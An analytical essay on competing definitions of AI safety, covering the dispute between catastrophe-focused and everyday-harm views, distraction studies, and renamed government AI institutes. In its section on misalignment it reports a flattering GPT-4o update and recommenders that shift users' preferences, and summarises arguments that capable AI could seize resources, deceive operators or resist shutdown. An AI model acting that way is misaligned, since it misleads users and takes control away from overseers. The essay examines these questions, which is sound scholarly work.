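| Argue philosophically that capable machines would seek power | In | In | Out |
| Work out when a welfare office owes people an explanation | Out, unless the aim is to reduce harm | Out | Out |

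Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would endorse the first definition if asked but often work by the second. Wikipedia's article on AI safety has the same tension. It defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, but describes it as particularly concerned with existential risk.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which definition would be most useful, whatever people currently mean by the term. They judge each definition by whether it explains what existing safety research has in common and whether adopting it would help reduce harm.

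One argument for including these harms in safety research is that most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models, and its techniques seldom depend on how severe a harm is. A language model can write both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training text contained such things. Limiting the field to catastrophic harms would separate research on these two problems even though they have the same cause. Defining the field as engineering would exclude philosophical work on whether machines would seek power, which has been central to safety research from the start.

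The second test compares three imaginary research communities, each of which uses one of the definitions to choose its projects and expert advisers. The first community picks whatever would reduce harm most. The other two reject some useful projects before comparing them. The catastrophic definition also encourages researchers to write that their results will carry over to more powerful systems. If two teams ran similar experiments on a current model, only the team that made this claim would be doing safety research by that definition. Researchers who already accept the definition are the most likely to make the claim.

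Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude from this that researchers on social and catastrophic harms should publish in the same places, that companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders should consider proposals that never mention catastrophe.

### Focus, methods and justice

One worry is that a broad field would neglect the worst risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophic risks would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevents more harm than other work, though they suspect that it often doesn't.

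This reply assumes that a committee can compare the projects. In the earlier invented example, fixing a hospital score saved 50,000 years of healthy life, while a project on catastrophe saved between 10,000 and 100,000. A committee that took the midpoint of the two guesses, 55,000, would fund the catastrophe project, while one that wanted evidence would fund the hospital project, and both could say they were choosing on merit. One advantage of a specialised field is that somebody keeps working on a problem even when the evidence is too poor for it to win such comparisons.

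The example of the three imagined communities also ignores everyone outside them, including the AI ethics researchers who already study everyday harms. Safety research could reasonably leave those harms to them, as a cancer institute can ignore heart disease if another institute studies it. The better argument for a broad definition is that the field's name brings influence, because a government that holds a summit on AI safety will tend to invite people from the field called AI safety.

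Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, examine what happens when the definition of safety widens, without saying whether it should. *Concept creep* is a term from psychology for the way words about harm come to cover milder cases and new kinds of case. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression among children and now also covers adults at work. Fearnley and Habli start from traditional safety science, in which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. They argue that in AI, "safety" has spread from this meaning to systemic injustice and human extinction, and to milder harms such as a chatbot's effect on someone's mood.

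By this account, safety researchers who worry about extinction have also stretched the word "safety". But that conclusion depends on which earlier use of the word we start from. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that the catastrophic meaning is as old as the phrase "AI safety", and if we start from that phrase, only the everyday harms are a later addition.

Fearnley and Habli see some benefits in the broad definition of safety, which gives engineers a reason to look for more kinds of harm and requires developers to be explicit about which ones they have dealt with. The main drawback is that it makes safety cover too much. They quote the technology journalist Reed Albergotti, who compared the broad definition to making the US workplace safety agency responsible for discrimination and layoffs as well as injuries. They also warn that a vague definition lets companies present ordinary improvements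 in a model as progress on safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a similar complaint about the narrow definition, which lets a company talk about future catastrophes while resisting rules for its present products. Since companies can exploit either definition, the risk of exploitation is a weak reason to prefer one.

Differences in method are a more serious obstacle to a single field, because researchers can't test a forecast of extinction the way they can test a score used in a hospital. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, argues that safety engineering can still connect the two kinds of work. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine all developed backup systems, continuous monitoring and rules that change with the evidence, and early aircraft inspections grew into today's airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. Kasirzadeh offers this history in reply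 to the objection that fixes for present systems won't work on a superintelligent one. The reply is only partial, because regulators could investigate crashes and learn from them, which nobody could do after an extinction. But smaller failures may still give useful warning, and a field can contain several methods, as medicine does.

The hardest objection to the Safety Conception is that some wrongs do not depend on how much harm a system does. Suppose two welfare models each cause 100 innocent people to be investigated. The first model's errors are split evenly between two groups of equal size, while 90 of the second model's errors fall on one group. If each investigation is equally harmful, the total harm is the same, but the second model may be unjust. A person whom a model flags correctly may also be entitled to an explanation, even if giving one prevents no harm.

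Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept much of this. They write that even their broad definition of safety research mostly excludes questions of power and legitimacy, justice for people AI has already harmed, and transparency valued for its own sake. That makes their advice to abolish separate ethics teams puzzling. If a company merged its ethics team into a safety team whose purpose was to reduce harm, nobody would clearly be responsible for the questions that harm reduction leaves out.

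### Is a harmful feed an early case of misalignment?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that many catastrophic risks are larger versions of familiar ones. AI that permanently undermines democracy, for instance, would be an extreme case of the political harms researchers already study. People who want the field to include everyday harms can go further and say that a feed ranked by engagement is already a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues something other than what people want from it.

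The case for including these harms in safety research rests on a shared mechanism, since Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to any system that optimises an incomplete objective, whether it ranks posts or runs a power grid. The simulated recommenders also learned to shift their users' preferences without being told to, and safety researchers expect this kind of unintended behaviour from more capable systems.

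It is hard to say whom the feed is misaligned with. If a company wants advertising revenue and its feed provides it, the feed is doing what its owner wants, and the conflict is between the company and its users. A technique that made AI systems follow their owners' wishes more faithfully would not help those users, and might make the feed more harmful. The GPT-4o update that made the model more flattering is a better example of misalignment, because OpenAI's own guidelines discouraged flattery.

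The arguments for catastrophe also depend on agency. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini summarise them, more capable systems will pursue goals through long series of unsupervised actions, and those goals may conflict with human flourishing. Such a system would have reason to gather resources, which are useful for almost any goal, and might also resist being switched off. Nothing comparable has happened with feeds, whose weights engineers can change whenever they like.

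| | Health-care score | Engagement-ranked feed | GPT-4o update | Imagined system that escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised a poor proxy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Went against its developer's wishes | Partly | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Pursued a long-term plan | No | No evidence in the feeds studied | No evidence | Yes |
| Resisted correction | No | No | No; OpenAI reversed it in days | Yes |

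The continuity argument therefore holds for the choice of objectives but not for loss of control. Safety researchers can learn from feeds how a measurable target drifts away from what people value, and how long a company will leave a known harm in place. But experience with feeds provides almost no evidence about whether a machine would deceive its operators or resist being shut down.

A feed can be hard to correct even if it does not resist correction, because the people who could change it profit from leaving it alone. The same could happen with a far more powerful system that was making its owner rich. This is the structural risk that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described.

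*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) instead makes a causal connection, arguing that the harms of present systems can make other existential risks worse. For example, a country whose citizens had stopped trusting one another might respond badly to a pandemic. A social media feed could contribute to that distrust without resembling a superintelligent machine. But the argument depends on how strong the link is, and field experiments have found that feed ranking has only small effects on hostility between political parties. The paper presents its argument as a first step and suggests that researchers estimate how likely each pathway is.

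### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Opponents of the catastrophic definition often say that it takes attention from people whom AI is harming now. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* criticises, urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI posed risks today. Britain's House of Lords similarly warned that fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?*

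*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into two causal claims. The first is that such talk has effects such as more hype and investment in AI, and the second is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. Either claim could be false. ChatGPT's success may have caused both the investment and the fear of extinction, and investment in AI does not have to reduce concern about its harms. But the paper grants that technology executives who oppose regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from present harms.

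Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the claim holds for public opinion. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some groups saw five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

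Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they slightly increased the belief that AI could cause such harms. In the second, they lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of 10, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The third and largest experiment found a rise of 0.11 points. Based on its reported figures, the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, which does not support a drop as large as the second experiment's. Participants in every group of the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

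The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in taking this result as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. People can rate both kinds of risk as more worrying at once, but a funder with a fixed budget can't spend more on both. Reading a few headlines in a survey also differs from following years of news coverage, in which a story about extinction may replace one about discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar view, that the study is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open any effects on funding, expertise and regulation.

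There is much less evidence about money. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. These cuts are consistent with distraction, but companies might have made them anyway to save money. Charitable funding shows no obvious decline. In August 2023, a few months after prominent researchers and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years. Nobody knows whether such groups would have received more if the public had never heard of extinction risk.

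Ethics research also kept roughly the same share of the conference papers that Silva and Oduro counted, while safety research grew.

Government attention is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with discrimination, privacy and lost jobs as well as threats to national security. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit, held days later, three of the four discussions of risk concerned subjects related to existential risk. Time at a meeting is limited, so this is a clearer case of one topic displacing another than anything in the surveys. However, this was only one summit, and governments could deal with everyday harms elsewhere.

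### Whose harm counts as a catastrophe

Silva and Oduro have a deeper objection, which would stand even if talk of extinction distracted nobody. They draw on Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican theorist who argued that modern Western thought treats the white middle-class man as if he stood for all of humanity. On their reading, safety researchers reserve the word "catastrophe" for events that would affect such men, and call harm to Black communities "bias".

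They cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who told *Rolling Stone* that machines replacing humans as the leading intelligence would be a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. They also found that only three of 254 papers focused on race used the vocabulary of safety to describe racial harm. From this they conclude that whether a harm is treated as catastrophe or as bias depends on who is harmed rather than how severe the harm is.

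The count shows that researchers use different words for the two kinds of harm, but it doesn't explain why. Hinton's comparison could be based on the number of people harmed, since extinction would kill everyone, including every Black person. Severity and scale can explain much of the ranking without any assumption about whose life matters more.

Their objection is stronger against definitions that count only large single events. Suppose a flawed score leads to two avoidable deaths a year at each of 1,000 hospitals. That is 2,000 deaths a year, but a policy that applies only to incidents with at least 1,000 deaths would not cover them. If most of those patients were Black, the policy would leave out a large harm to one group without anyone having chosen to ignore it. A policy that added up harm over time would cover these deaths.

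Silva and Oduro also repeat Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's argument that the intellectual roots of AI safety lie in eugenics. Such a history can be a reason to look for prejudice in the field's assumptions about intelligence and human worth, but it can't settle whether an advanced system would escape human control.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?* argues that neither the debate about utopia and doom nor the usual list of immediate harms properly describes the dangers in the global South. Broadening safety research to include present harms would not by itself determine whose harms researchers study.

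### How far apart the two fields are

The main evidence for a social divide between safety and ethics researchers is Roytburg and Miller's study of 6,442 papers, which found that 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. To see how much of this separation was due to chance, they randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among researchers. In the real network, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected by five or fewer co-author links, compared with 21.5% after shuffling. So the gap is real, but by this measure only about a fifth fewer pairs are connected than would be by chance.

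The shuffled network also weakens one of their more striking claims, that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two fields. The figure was still 86.4% after shuffling, because prolific authors connect most of this network whatever their subject.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers to see whether the two fields study similar problems, which co-authorship can't show. Both fields worked on unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, shifts in data and explaining models' decisions, but often for different reasons. Ethics researchers wanted explanations so that people could hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers wanted to use them to prevent failures. Ethics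 researchers also frequently included affected people in their studies, which safety researchers almost never did.

The wording of safety and ethics papers has become more similar over time, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. Their samples also exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because the ethics papers came from two conferences devoted to ethics and society, while most of the safety papers came from selected laboratories and individual researchers. The comparison is therefore partly between institutions.

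They describe four ways of handling the divide:

- **Radical confrontation:** each side tries to discredit the other.
- **Disengagement:** researchers avoid the disagreement, perhaps by saying they just want to get on with technical work.
- **Compartmentalised coexistence:** the two sides share conferences or committees but divide up the problems and rarely discuss how these connect.
- **Critical bridging:** researchers work together on shared problems while stating openly where they disagree.

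*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is close to the third view, since it left fairness research to others. The health-care algorithm shows the drawback of this division, because it was a problem for both fairness and safety research.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer the fourth. Their data show shared problems to work on, but don't show that joint projects produce better results than separate ones. They also acknowledge that confrontation can be useful when a compromise would only help a company look responsible. A researcher who thinks a product should not exist has little to gain from helping its maker improve it.

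### What official definitions decide

In law, the definition of safety determines what a developer must check. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights called for safe and effective systems and included discrimination among the harms to prevent. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed, dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could satisfy either one and fail the other. The health-care algorithm, for example, would have been a problem under the Blueprint but not under the bill.

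Government institutes have moved between such definitions. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) recounts that US Vice President Kamala Harris, at the time of the 2023 summit, defined AI safety as covering threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. The British government set up an AI Safety Institute at about the same time. Fearnley and Habli quote the institute's early description of its work, which listed biased outputs, systemic discrimination and psychological effects among the properties relevant to safety.

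In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new centre was to work with companies on voluntary standards and evaluate demonstrable risks to national security, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

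Neither government adopted any of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's three definitions. Fraud is not a catastrophe under those definitions, and discrimination is a harm. Both governments used security as the test instead, which favours harms that hostile people cause deliberately over harms that nobody intended.

These changes do not prove the distraction argument, even though they dropped bias as a priority and kept weapons as one. The American government removed the word "safety" too, and presented the change as a way to promote innovation and avoid regulation. Political opposition to regulating AI explains that decision better than too much concern about extinction does.

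An institute can narrow its remit without doing damage if another public body takes over the work it gives up. A health regulator could test hospital scores for discrimination, and a consumer regulator could study how chatbots affect their users. To do this well, the regulators would need access to the systems and would need staff who know how to test them. Renaming an institute doesn't give them either.
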